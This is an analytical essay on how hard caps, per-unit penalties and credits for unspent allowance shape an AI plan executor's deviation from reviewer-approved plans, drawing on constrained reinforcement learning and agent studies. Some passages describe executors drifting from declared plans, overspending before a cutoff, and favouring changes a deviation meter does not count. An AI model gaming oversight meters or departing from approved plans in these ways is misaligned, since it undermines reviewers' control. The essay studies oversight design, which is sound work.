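# Hard caps, per-unit penalties and credit for unspent allowance in the objectives of plan executors

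## Executors, approved plans and the allowance for deviation

A plan executor is a system that carries out a plan approved by a separate reviewer, who may be a person or another AI system. Because the world rarely matches a plan exactly, the reviewer normally permits a certain amount of deviation, called the allowance. An executor that maximises a score needs a rule for how deviation affects that score. The simplest rule is a hard cap, which forbids deviation beyond the allowance and leaves the score unchanged for deviation within it. A per-unit penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every unit of deviation, starting with the first. A credit for unspent allowance adds to the score for every unit the executor leaves unused. All three rules restrain deviation, but each gives the executor a different reason to make or skip the next change to the plan.

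### Separate roles for planning, approval and execution

The division between planning and execution goes back to early work on AI planning. STRIPS, a 1972 robot problem-solving system, relied on an execution monitor called PLANEX, which detected when a plan had failed and replanned to return to the original course (*The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, 2014).

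Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a fuller division of roles, which he calls "open agency". Generative models produce many candidate plans, critics help people choose among them, and task-specific systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps while independent monitors provide grounds for revising it. One of his arguments is that a system that both plans and acts may hold its plan in a form nobody can read. A plan passed between systems must at least be in a form the receiving system can interpret, and reviewers can reject a plan that is poorly explained. Drexler grants that a single system may be efficient and harmless for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving.

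He divides the work by role, and one very capable model could fill every role. An executor may therefore be able to see a better plan than the approved one, so a lack of ability cannot keep it to that plan. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay on the same architecture, takes an optimistic view of bounded assignments, where "optimization means minimizing—not maximizing—resource consumption". That is right for an executor whose score includes the resources it uses. But bounding the assignment does not ensure this, because an executor scored only on its result gains nothing by using fewer resources.

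### Why an executor needs room

An approved plan can become outdated when a file it relies on is moved, a supplier raises its price, or a road on the delivery route closes. If the executor had no allowance for deviation, it would have to stop and ask each time, leaving the reviewer to do much of the work. But an executor with an unlimited allowance could write a new plan and follow that instead of the one the reviewer approved.

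Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, develops a mathematical theory of what an agent should do when part of its plan fails, such as when an airline cancels a booked flight or a software service starts rejecting requests. The agent can repair the plan, replan from scratch, or give up the goal and hand the problem to a human. Tewari defines the footprint of a broken action as that action plus every later action that depends on it, directly or indirectly. If one of n actions breaks at random, the expected footprint is 1 + R/n, where R is the number of pairs of actions in which one depends on the other. For a plan of ten actions, the expected footprint is 1 if the actions are unrelated, 3 if they form two parallel chains of five, and 5.5 if each action feeds the next, which makes R 45.

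These figures are worst cases, since a substitute with the same effect, such as another copy of the missing file, leaves the later steps intact. Still, an allowance of three changes would be ample for the errands and probably too small for the single chain. A reviewer who gives every plan the same allowance therefore treats some plans much more strictly than others.

Executors also deviate from plans when nothing in particular has gone wrong. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans, then passed each plan to a generic step-by-step executor running on the same model, with nothing to enforce the plan. A run passed a rule-based check if it contained the planned steps in the planned order, even with extra actions in between. The share of runs that passed ranged from 12.1% (Gemma-4-26B on software repairs) to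 67.9% (DeepSeek-V4 on web tasks). Runs with longer plans passed less often. On simulated household tasks, Qwen3.6-35B followed 36.5% of its plans with four or five steps and 9.5% of those with six or seven.

When the researchers switched to executors that imposed the declared structure, success rose from 0.48 to 0.92 on the household tasks and from 0.36 to 0.44 on the software repairs. This suggests that much of the drift was not useful adaptation. The inference is loose, because some of the new executors could also revise the plan midway or try several plans and keep the best run. The models had also written the plans themselves, without a reviewer. Still, the result gives a reason to limit deviation as well as to permit it.

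### Meters of deviation

To limit deviation, a reviewer needs a meter, which is a rule or instrument that turns the executor's conduct into a number of units, written d. The obvious meter counts changes. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared repairing a plan with replanning from scratch, and argued that staying close to the old plan is valuable in itself. Their measure counts the actions dropped from the old plan plus those added in the new one, so replacing one action counts as two changes. In one set of their runs, according to Tewari, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%.

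This count ignores order, which is awkward for an approved plan. "Back up the database, then delete the old copy" and the same two actions in reverse are at distance zero. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, close the gap by finding the longest sequence of actions that both plans contain in the same order and counting whatever falls outside it. Reversing a two-step plan then leaves one action missing and one extra, out of four in the two plans together, for a difference of 0.5. They also compare the final states that the plans should produce, as the share of facts about the world that differ. Their combined deviation is

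α × (difference in actions) + (1 − α) × (difference in final state),

with a default α of one half. (They report one minus this sum, as a measure of closeness.) Setting α low would suit a reviewer who cares mostly about where things end up.

The choice of unit also affects which deviations count. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), a study of AI travel agents, counts changed commitments, such as the flight on a route or the hotel in a city, and disregards how much text the agent rewrote. A reviewer could weight the changes, counting a new supplier as five units and a renamed folder as a tenth of one. Any such weights are a judgement about what matters, and the executor will use them to trade one change against another.

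Whether d can go back down depends on how it is measured. If an executor books a different hotel and later restores the original booking, a running count of changes stands at two, but the distance between the planned and actual itineraries is zero. The running count suits a reviewer who has to check each change as it happens, while the distance suits one who looks only at the outcome. Whichever measure the reviewer picks will miss some conduct, and an executor with a reason to keep d low may favor changes that the measure does not count.

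### The three objectives

Let V(d) be the best score that the executor can reach on its task with d units of deviation, and let B be the allowance. The hard cap is then

maximise V(d) subject to d ≤ B.

With a per-unit penalty of p the executor's problem becomes

maximise V(d) − p·d.

And with a credit of c for each unit of unspent allowance it is

maximise V(d) + c·(B − d) subject to d ≤ B.

The penalty formula does not include B, so it forbids no amount of deviation, and p alone determines how strongly deviation is discouraged. Both p and c are in the same units as the score, so a reviewer needs some idea of how large V is to choose either.

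Tewari's agent has a penalty objective, which subtracts a "stability price" for each unit of distance between the old plan and the new one, partly because human overseers may have approved the old one. Planning research also includes a stricter rule, which minimises d among the plans that still work. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* presents the first planning method that guarantees such a minimum, and *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* describes the same aim as an ideal for itineraries. An executor following this rule would replace a cancelled flight but would never exchange a working flight for a cheaper one. The rule is sensible if the reviewer wants only a working plan, but it excludes deviations that improve on the plan, and those deviations make the choice among the three formulas difficult.

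### Objectives and outside cutoffs

Each formula describes a score that developers can use to train an executor or to steer a planner's search. In either case the executor optimises the score, more or less well. Writing the limit into a language model's instructions is a weaker method. Other software can also enforce the limit, in which case the agent's own objective need not mention it. Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page for software that runs AI agents, describes ceilings on money, tokens (the chunks of text that language models process) and working time. When a run crosses a ceiling, the software stops it and reports which limit was crossed.

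Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the documentation of a feature for its Claude models, describes both a target and a cutoff. The target, called the task budget, is an advisory number of tokens for a whole job. The model sees a running countdown and paces itself by it, but may exceed the budget when interrupting an action would do more harm than finishing it. The cutoff is a separate, enforced limit on output tokens per request, and output that reaches it stops there, even if unfinished. Neither quite matches the hard cap in the formula, which the executor takes into account from the start and never exceeds.

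*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) explains how the difference affects behaviour. It studies an agent that maximises its expected reward while keeping its accumulated cost within B at every step, with probability one. To do this well, the agent must keep track of what it has already spent, and the paper proves that policies without that memory can be arbitrarily bad. The paper contrasts this problem with set-ups in which the environment ends the episode once the agent overspends, but the agent keeps the reward it has earned. Such an agent has an incentive to overspend because it loses only the reward it would have collected afterwards, so it can take the early gains and leave the plan half done.

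Scoring can fix this. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can predict their own resource use, and counts a run that exceeds its token cap as a failure. An agent that optimised that score would have a strong incentive to stay under the cap.

*BAGEN* caps tokens and turns, and in a simulated warehouse it caps dollars, weeks and storage space. Most experiments that bear on the three designs similarly limit tokens, steps, tool calls or side effects, not deviation from an approved plan. Any inference from them to plan deviation is therefore an argument by analogy. One weakness of the analogy is that a unit of deviation, unlike a token, is not the same in every task, because it is defined only relative to a particular plan and a chosen way of measuring it.

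### A numerical example

Suppose that d units of deviation add 12d − d²/2 to the executor's score, so that the next unit is worth 12 − d. The first changes are worth the most because they replace things the job would stall without, while later ones only make the result somewhat better.

Suppose also that this added score fairly measures the deviation's benefit to the reviewer, and that each unit of deviation places a burden of 8 on the reviewer. The burden might consist of the time it takes to check a change and the trouble the change causes people who had relied on the old plan. The reviewer's net gain is then 12d − d²/2 − 8d, or 4d − d²/2.

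| Deviation d | Added to the executor's score | Cost to the reviewer | Reviewer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 6 | 54 | 48 | 6 |
| 8 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| 12 | 72 | 96 | −24 |

The best amount is 4 units, where the value of the next unit equals its cost of 8. The net gain at that point is also 8. The executor's score keeps rising up to 12 units because it doesn't include the reviewer's cost unless the designer adds that cost to the objective.

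A constant cost of 8 is a simplification. Tewari points out that real costs often have two parts, a fixed charge for reopening the plan and a charge for each changed action. A fixed charge of less than 8 would leave the best amount of deviation at 4, and a larger one would make it best not to deviate.

The allowance in the example is 10, well above the best amount of 4, because the reviewer has to set it before anyone knows what the executor will run into. If a more serious disruption made the next unit worth 18 − d, the best amount would be 10.

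## The hard cap and the tendency to use the whole allowance

Under a hard cap, the executor in the example has a reason to use all 10 units of its allowance, although 4 would be best for the reviewer. The argument has three premises:

1. The executor optimises, meaning that it picks whatever conduct gives it the highest score.
2. At every point below the cap, further deviation would still raise that score.
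3. Deviation below the cap costs the executor nothing.

If all three are true, the executor gains nothing by stopping below B, so it stops only at B. The executor need not like deviating or want to deceive anyone. One that tries in good faith to do the task as well as possible would behave the same way.

In the example, the executor continues past 4 units because its score does not include the burden on the reviewer. At 10 units, the reviewer is 10 worse off than if the executor had followed the plan exactly, and 18 worse off than at 4 units. A cap of 4 would have prevented this without changing the executor's motives.

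But the reviewer has to set the cap in advance, and a cap of 4 is too tight for the more serious disruption, where the next unit is worth 18 − d. In that case the reviewer gains 50 if the executor uses all 10 units, but only 32 with a cap of 4. Full use is therefore harmful only when the cap is too loose for the job. The reviewer loses 18 by setting a cap of 10 in the ordinary case or a cap of 4 in the serious one. If the two cases are equally likely, the best single cap is 7, which leaves the reviewer 4.5 short of the best possible gain in each case.

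There is also a case for not penalizing deviation below the limit. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduce OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing whether agents can learn within safety limits. They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the measured unsafe behavior no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. That is plausible for a robot that has to keep clear of obstacles. It doesn't fit the reviewer in the example, who bears a burden of 8 from the first unit on, though it might fit one who has already set aside an afternoon to check ten changes.

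### Complementary slackness and the shadow price

A standard way to analyse a capped problem is to replace the cap with a price. Suppose that the executor pays λ for each unit above B and receives λ for each unit below it, so that it maximises

V(d) − λ·(d − B).

For a score like V, whose gains shrink steadily, some λ makes the executor choose the same d as it would under the cap. At that choice the value of the next unit equals λ, and

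λ·(B − d) = 0,

where neither factor is negative. This equation is the condition of complementary slackness. Since the product is zero, at least one factor must be zero: either the executor has used its whole allowance or the price is zero.

The price λ is the shadow price of the allowance, or what one more unit of it would be worth to the executor. In the example it is 12 − B for any cap up to 12, which gives 2 at a cap of 10 and 8 at a cap of 4. (Strictly, it is a rate at the margin. A whole eleventh unit would add 1.5, because the value of further deviation falls from 2 to 1 along the way.)

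| Cap B | Deviation used | Executor's score | Shadow price | Reviewer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 59.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 70 | 2 | −10 |
| 12 | 12 | 72 | 0 | −24 |
| 15 | 12 | 72 | 0 | −24 |

With a cap of 15, the executor stops at 12 because no further change would improve the result, and the other 3 units are worthless to it. The cap is right when the shadow price equals the reviewer's cost per unit, which is 8. If the shadow price is lower, the cap is too loose, and the executor is making changes worth less than 8 per unit. If it is higher, the cap blocks changes the reviewer would want.

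This picture depends on changes coming in small pieces. Suppose the only worthwhile changes are two new suppliers, at 6 units each. With a cap of 11, the executor can switch one supplier and leaves 5 units unspent. With a cap of 12 it can switch both, so one more unit of allowance is worth a great deal at 11 even though 5 units are unspent. McMahan and Zhu prove that strict caps behave this way in general. The knapsack problem, packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, is a special case of choosing actions under such a cap, and the best attainable score can jump when the limit moves slightly. An unspent remainder is therefore weak evidence that the cap is not limiting the executor.

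### Four kinds of cap

"Hard cap" covers several different rules in practice, and they give an executor different reasons to approach the limit.

A cutoff ends the run when the executor reaches the limit. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule for web-search agents, whose runs stop when they use up their allowance of either searches or page visits. A cutoff gives the executor no reason to stay well below the limit unless unfinished work lowers its score. A cutoff on deviation could also leave a plan in a worse state than either the old version or the new one. For example, an executor that needs three units to move a database, but starts with one unit left, would stop after the first step.

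Under a zeroed reward, a run that exceeds the limit can continue but scores zero. This gives an executor that cannot predict its own deviation exactly a reason to leave a margin. In the example, a run with 9 units scores 67.5 and a run with 10 scores 70. If aiming for 10 carries more than about a 3.6% chance of going over, the executor does better to stop safely at 9. The margin grows with the uncertainty and the score at stake, so a zeroed reward combined with a noisy meter can keep use well below the cap.

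An average limit applies to the mean over many runs, so one run can exceed it if others stay far enough below it. According to *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026), average limits are the standard form in safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error under safety limits. Suppose the executor has one ordinary job and one serious one, with an average limit of 10 units of deviation. It will shift deviation towards the serious job until the next unit would add the same amount to its score in both. This happens at 7 units in the ordinary job and 13 in the serious one, which gives a total score of 209, compared with 200 for 10 units in each.

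If the reviewer loses a flat 8 per unit, the reviewer also gains 9 from this shift. But a reviewer who chose 10 because nobody can check more than ten changes to one plan now has a plan with thirteen. An average limit of 10 would also allow 99 unchanged plans and one with a thousand changes. McMahan and Zhu show that the best policies under an average limit can violate a strict limit by any amount. Lowering the average limit until the policy meets the strict one can produce a policy that is arbitrarily far from the best.

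A probability limit requires that the chance of exceeding B stay below some level, such as 5%, but it doesn't limit the size of the excess. An executor that can tell its jobs apart would save its permitted violations for the jobs where exceeding B helps most. In those jobs it would deviate for as long as deviation helped, up to 18 units in the serious disruption. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) discusses this rule alongside a related one that limits the average excess, which accounts for how far each run goes over.

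Jiang and colleagues also show how a designer can enforce a probability limit through the score. The designer subtracts k points for every unit used in any run that exceeds B. An optimising executor will not lose more in penalties than it could gain by ignoring the cap. In the example it could gain at most 2 points, by moving from 70 to 72. Every violating run loses it more than 10k points, so the share of violating runs cannot exceed 2/(10k), and a k of 4 holds that share to 5%. This bound is cautious, because in an example this simple a k of 0.2 would already make every violation lower the score.

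### Whether executors optimise

In the Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues trained simulated robots to maximise reward for reaching goals, pressing buttons or pushing boxes while avoiding hazards and fragile objects. Each step with an unsafe interaction counted as one unit, and the limit was an average of 25 units per run of 1,000 steps. Two of the training methods used an adjustable penalty per unit, as in the λ formula above. Training raised the penalty while the average was over the limit and lowered it while the average was under, which should push use towards the limit from both directions.

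Across 18 environments, the two methods cut the average excess over the limit to 2.6% and 1.8% of the excess for an agent trained without a limit. A third method, Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update, cut it only to 59%. These scores count only the excess, so an agent that averaged 24 units and one that averaged 3 would both score zero. The scores therefore suggest that the agents roughly kept to the limit, but don't show whether they used all of it. The first two methods also earned only 24% and 33% of the reward of the agent trained without a limit. Part of that shortfall came from a failure to learn, since the four-legged robots trained with these methods earned almost no reward.

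Brahmanage and Kumar later compared five methods that learn only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. On 21 Safety Gym tasks, the methods' average costs were 0.57, 0.76, 1.06, 1.10 and 3.18 times the limit. Two of the five came close to the limit on average, but there was no general tendency to settle there. Results also varied widely across tasks, so an average near 1 can combine runs far below the limit with runs far above it.

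Brahmanage and Kumar's own method has the lowest figure, 0.57. It estimates the least further use of the allowance that could follow each action and rules out actions for which too little allowance remains. The method is proven safe in unpredictable environments, but the proof allows its rule to be stricter than the limit. In small test worlds, it matched the optimum when moves were reliable but was slightly too careful when they were not. Another method used just 7% of the limit on nine driving tasks, but its slightly negative reward suggests that its use was low because it was making little progress.

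Language-model agents not trained on the capped objective fit the first premise less well. Liu and colleagues tested Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro on BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires persistent web searching. They varied the allowance for each tool from 10 to 100 calls and measured how many calls the agent made.

| Calls allowed per tool | Mean searches | Mean page visits | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
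| 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% |

The agent did not use the larger allowances in full. With 100 searches available, it used about 14. Liu and colleagues conclude that a larger allowance alone fails to improve performance, which is slightly too strong, since accuracy rose by 2.3 points. But it is hard to attribute most of that gain to the extra searches, because nearly all of it came between allowances of 30 and 100, where the mean number of searches rose by less than 0.5. The result at 100 also has a reported margin of ±1.2 points.

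The agent stopped searching even though further calls could help. The same researchers built a fuller system, BATS, which uses any calls left after it has found and checked an answer to start new attempts. It answered 24.6% of the questions correctly, against 18.7% for a version that stopped at its first verified answer. The ordinary agent's instructions did not penalize extra calls, but it stopped because it believed that it had a good enough answer or was stuck. The first premise, that the agent chooses its conduct to get the highest score the cap allows, was therefore false.

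The agent also had no running count of its used and remaining calls. When Liu and colleagues added one, accuracy with an allowance of 100 calls rose from 12.6% to 14.6%, and the agent kept improving with larger allowances where the ordinary one had levelled off. The count came with an instruction to make the best use of the available resources, which may explain part of the gain. By analogy, a plan executor may leave allowance unused simply because it isn't keeping track, and a countdown added to help it stay within the cap may also encourage it to use more.

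### Whether more deviation keeps helping

The second premise is the most likely to vary between tasks. A delivery route can always be a little faster and a report a little better written, so an executor scored on quality may keep finding improvements for as long as the reviewer permits them. An executor that only has to deliver a parcel by noon gains nothing from further changes once it can do so. In one of Brahmanage and Kumar's simulated running tasks, the best-performing method earned the highest reward at 1% of the cost limit, so its agent had no reason to move towards the limit.

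Experiments on the length of model outputs show something similar. In *THINKPRUNE*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The reward was 1 if a correct answer appeared within a token limit and 0 otherwise. It did not depend on how many tokens a model used below the limit, so once an answer was correct, a few more tokens usually left the reward unchanged.

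Before this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 10,355 tokens on four sets of mathematics problems. Training with a limit of 4,000 tokens reduced the mean to 5,232. Limits of 3,000 and 2,000 reduced it to 4,940 and 4,650, so halving the limit from 4,000 to 2,000 shortened the output by only 11%. Tightening the limit in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000, reduced the mean to 3,574. Accuracy barely changed, from 56.8% before training to 57.4% after staged training.

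These lengths do not measure use under an enforced cap. The tests allowed 32,768 tokens, and the trained models often exceeded their training limits on hard problems. The staged model averaged 1,938 tokens on the easiest set and 5,631 on the hardest, so it was adjusting to the difficulty of the problem and not filling a fixed quota. Hou and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep by taking the shortest outputs among those with acceptable accuracy, and that choice pushed the lengths down independently of the reward. (LACONIC, another method of training models to a token budget, did leave mean length near its budget.)

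About half of the tokens the untrained model originally produced evidently added nothing to its accuracy, which complicates the full-use argument in the opposite direction. A hard cap gives an executor no reason to avoid useless deviation that doesn't harm its score. With a cap of 15, an executor whose score stayed flat after 12 units could stop at 12 or continue to 15, depending on its habits. The drift that Oota and colleagues found in executors with nothing to enforce their plans may have been partly this kind of useless deviation.

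The extra tokens improved accuracy more for a model that reinforcement learning had already improved. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview's accuracy was 65.7% before the length training, 64.0% with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 61.7% with a limit of 2,000. The 2.3-point difference between the two limits is a rough empirical counterpart to a shadow price, because it estimates the value to that model of raising the limit by 2,000 tokens. A reviewer could likewise estimate the value of a larger deviation allowance by running the same jobs under two caps, though the estimate would apply only to similar plans and the same meter.

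### Whether deviation below the cap is free

An executor can have reasons to use less than its full allowance even when the score has no per-unit penalty for deviation. Making a change may take time or money that the score does count. Using the last few units is risky if exceeding the cap reduces the reward to zero. And if one allowance covers a whole job, a unit used early is not available later.

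Suppose the executor has one unit left and could use it now on a change worth 3. It expects a 50% chance of a later disruption in which the unit would be worth 9. Keeping the unit is worth 4.5 on average, so it waits. The cap therefore discourages early deviation, even though the score doesn't penalize it. But if the job is nearly over and the disruption hasn't come, the unit is no longer valuable as a reserve, and the executor should use it on any improvement, much as US government offices rush to spend expiring funds at the end of the fiscal year. An executor that has used little of its allowance halfway through the job may therefore still use all of it by the end.

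The same reasoning extends across jobs when the limit applies to their average, because using less in one job leaves more for the next. If a cutoff or zeroed reward applies to each job separately, the executor loses any units it has not used by the time the job ends.

### When to expect full use

A reviewer should expect an executor to use its whole allowance when developers have trained it, or a planner has set it, to maximise an open-ended measure of quality, worthwhile changes come in small pieces, and it can track its deviation accurately. The cap then in effect becomes the amount of deviation, so the reviewer should set it at a level that would be acceptable if the executor used every unit. Full use is less likely when the task has a clear finish, when exceeding the cap would forfeit the whole reward and the meter is noisy, or when the executor is a language model that only has the limit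 in its instructions. These expectations rest partly on analogy, since the experiments measured tokens, tool calls and unsafe contacts.

Average use is a poor test of whether a cap is restraining the executor. Liu and colleagues' agent averaged 7.87 searches under a limit of 10. When they raised the limit to 30, the average rose to 13.77, so the lower limit must have been stopping many of its runs. Raising it again to 100 changed almost nothing. A reviewer can test whether a deviation cap matters in the same way, by raising it on low-stakes jobs and seeing whether deviation rises too. The result may not last, because an executor with better tracking or further training could use allowance that its predecessor left unused.

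## The per-unit penalty compared with a cap

Under a penalty of p per unit, the executor keeps deviating as long as the next unit adds more than p to its score. In the example, the next unit after d units is worth 12 − d, so the executor stops at 12 − p units. A penalty of 8 leads to 4 units of deviation, which is the best amount for the reviewer and the same as under a cap of 4.

The penalty works here because it equals the burden each unit places on the reviewer, so the executor's objective matches the reviewer's net gain. The cap and the penalty no longer give the same result when the job changes. In the more serious disruption, where the next unit is worth 18 − d, an executor facing the same penalty still stops at the best amount, which is now 10 units. The best single cap for the two cases was 7, and it left the reviewer's net gain 4.5 below its maximum in each.

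### Matching a penalty to a cap

The theory that links caps to penalties is called Lagrangian duality. It builds on the λ formula for the shadow price, which lets the executor trade units of allowance at a price of λ. With a cap of 4 and rates up to 12, the executor's best score is

g(λ) = max over d of [V(d) − λ·(d − 4)] = (12 − λ)²/2 + 4λ.

The best score at rate λ, g(λ), can't be lower than the 40 available under the cap, because an executor that stays within 4 units incurs no penalty and may receive credit. It is 42 at rates of 6 and 10. At a rate of 8 it is exactly 40, so being allowed to exceed the cap doesn't raise the score, and the executor chooses 4 units anyway. Mathematicians call the search for the rate with the lowest g(λ) the dual problem. Since the 4λ in V(d) − λd + 4λ doesn't depend on d, the reviewer can drop it without affecting the executor's choice, which leaves an ordinary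 penalty of 8 per unit.

One half of this correspondence holds for any task. The amount of deviation the executor chooses under a penalty is also a best choice under a cap set at that amount. Any alternative within the cap would incur no larger penalty, so if it scored higher before the penalty, it would also score higher afterward. For this reason, Hugh Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) calls the method "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is correct, though it may not solve every capped problem.

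The other half, that every binding cap has a matching penalty, depends on diminishing returns. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a textbook appendix, proves the general result geometrically, using a graph of the best attainable score against the size of the cap. A penalty is a straight line whose slope is the penalty rate, and the executor picks the point where that line touches the curve from above. If the curve bends downward throughout, some line touches it at every point. If the curve sags somewhere, the lines touch it only on either side of the sag, so no penalty matches the caps in between.

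When changes are all-or-nothing, a cap can lead the executor to a choice that no per-unit penalty would. Suppose switching one supplier adds 6 units of deviation and gains 60, while switching another adds 5 units and gains 45. Under a cap of 5 units, the executor switches only the second supplier. Under a per-unit penalty, it switches both if the penalty is below 9, only the first if it is between 9 and 10, and neither if it is above 10.

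Even when a matching rate exists, the designer has to find it. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, describe this problem for robots that learn to move while keeping energy use or strain on the motors low. A designer who subtracts a fixed multiple of the energy use or strain from the reward has to guess the multiple. They instead set a minimum level of task success, and training adjusts the weight between the reward and the penalty until the robot meets it. The final weight is the matching rate, so the designer gets the rate by setting the limit.

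### All-or-nothing responses

Suppose a plan offers twelve identical changes, each using one unit and adding 9 to the score. With a penalty of 8.9 per unit, the executor makes all twelve, and with a penalty of 9.1 it makes none. At exactly 9, any number of changes from zero to twelve gives the same result after the penalty. A cap of 4 gives four changes without fine-tuning.

Increasing returns make the mismatch worse. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, analyse a small problem that can be restated in terms of deviation. The executor gains 1 − √(1 − d²) from d units of deviation, with d between 0 and 1, so each additional bit is worth more than the last. Under a cap of 0.5 it uses all 0.5, where the shadow price is about 0.58. But if the penalty is set at that rate, 0.5 becomes the worst choice. The executor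 would lose about 0.15 there, break even by not deviating, and gain about 0.42 by deviating fully. Any penalty below 1 leads to full deviation, and any penalty above 1 leads to none.

They also trained a small classifier that had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty rates spread over six orders of magnitude, and none gave an average of 70%. The average was 54% at a rate of 1 and at least 75% at the next rate up, 2.15. Of the rates that met the requirement, the one that came closest to 70% gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for a method that adjusts the rate during training. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable rate between 1 and 2.15. The experiment therefore shows only that the useful range can be narrow, and a classifier's probabilities are at best an analogy for deviation from a plan.

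An all-or-nothing response may be what the reviewer wants. If each of the twelve changes is worth 9 and places a burden of 8 on the reviewer, the reviewer is better off with all twelve, and a penalty of 8 per change leads the executor to make them all. The response is harmful when the reviewer wants some of the changes but not all, for example because the changes interact and twelve together are much harder to check than twelve separately.

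*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that limits and penalties produce the same set of best trade-offs for a general class of policies that can choose their actions at random. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this holds even though the problem is not convex in the policy. Random choice fills in the dips in the trade-off curve. For example, an executor could make all twelve changes in one job out of three and none in the others, for an average of four. But at the matching penalty rate of 9, any other mixture of the two would score equally well, so the rate alone doesn't secure that average. An average of four is also of little use to a reviewer who wants four changes in each plan.

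### Deviation without a ceiling

*Lagrange dual problem*, course notes from Virginia Tech, explains duality as a market in which a firm buys and sells units of a limit at a fixed price. A firm with enough to gain can buy as many units as it likes.

Suppose the executor finds an opportunity where, after d units of deviation, the next unit is worth 100 − d. With a penalty of 8 per unit, it deviates by 92 units, which may leave little of the approved plan. This is the right outcome, with a net gain of 4,232, if the executor's score correctly measures the reviewer's benefit and each unit really places a burden of 8 on the reviewer. But a reviewer would probably have estimated that burden from plans with a handful of changes, and the ninetieth change is unlikely to impose the same burden as the fourth.

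The score may also be wrong. Suppose a faulty cost estimate makes each change look worth 9 when it is worth nothing. An executor facing a penalty of 8 per change would make every such change it could find, and the reviewer would lose 8 on each. A cap of 10 changes would limit the loss to 80.

A large enough penalty on runs that exceed the allowance can have the same effect as a cap, but it has to be larger when the executor has more to gain from overrunning. Jiang and colleagues prove that an infinite penalty reproduces a strict limit on every run, and the finite penalty in their bounds rises with the gain from ignoring the limit. With a cap of 10, a penalty of 0.2 on every unit of an overrunning job was enough in the ordinary example, but with the opportunity worth 100 − d, it must be more than 56. If a reviewer sets the penalty based on ordinary jobs, it will be much too low for the exceptional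 job, where the cap matters most.

Ramirez and colleagues also object to fixed penalties on grounds of accountability. Under a penalty, a language model that must never give unsafe answers may end up giving a few in order to be slightly more helpful, though nobody agreed to that trade-off. People can check the system against a stated limit, and they can see when the limit is relaxed. By the same reasoning, raising an allowance from 10 to 15 openly changes the terms of approval, while lowering a penalty from 8 to 7 can look like routine tuning.

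They accept penalties for things that a designer wants to discourage but not forbid, where a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable would be artificial. Deviations from a plan can be of either kind. For example, a reviewer may want to discourage renaming folders, but would want to forbid payments to an unapproved supplier.

### When the reviewer doesn't know what deviation is worth

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, starts from the equivalence between the two kinds of control and asks what happens when a central planner must choose before knowing the producer's costs. If the planner sets a price, the producer picks the quantity after learning its costs. If the planner sets a quantity, the planner knows how much will be produced but not what it will cost. The product can be something like clean air, which a factory supplies by polluting less. Similarly, an executor supplies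 adherence to the plan by giving up useful deviations.

In the example, the first unit is worth either 8 or 16, with equal probability, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. Harm is fixed at 8 per unit. The executor learns which case it is in before it acts, but the reviewer must set the rule without knowing.

| First unit worth | Best deviation | Reviewer's net gain, penalty of 8 | Reviewer's net gain, cap of 4 |
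|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| 16 | 8 | 32 | 24 |
| Average | 4 | 16 | 8 |

The penalty leads to the right amount both times. The cap leads to 4 units both times and loses 8 on average, and no other single cap does better.

Now let harm rise with deviation, so that the next unit costs the reviewer 8 + β(d − 4). It still costs 8 at 4 units, but β more for each unit beyond that. Write x for the amount of deviation above or below 4, and θ for the surprise in its value, which is either +4 or −4. Moving from 4 units to 4 + x adds (8 + θ)x − x²/2 to the executor's score and 8x + βx²/2 to the harm. The reviewer's gain from the move is the difference:

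θx − (1 + β)x²/2.

Under the cap x is zero, and so is this gain. Under a penalty of 8 the executor chooses x = θ, which makes the gain θ²(1 − β)/2. The average of θ² is the variance of the value, σ², which is 16 here. The penalty's average advantage over the cap is therefore

σ²(1 − β)/2 = 8(1 − β).

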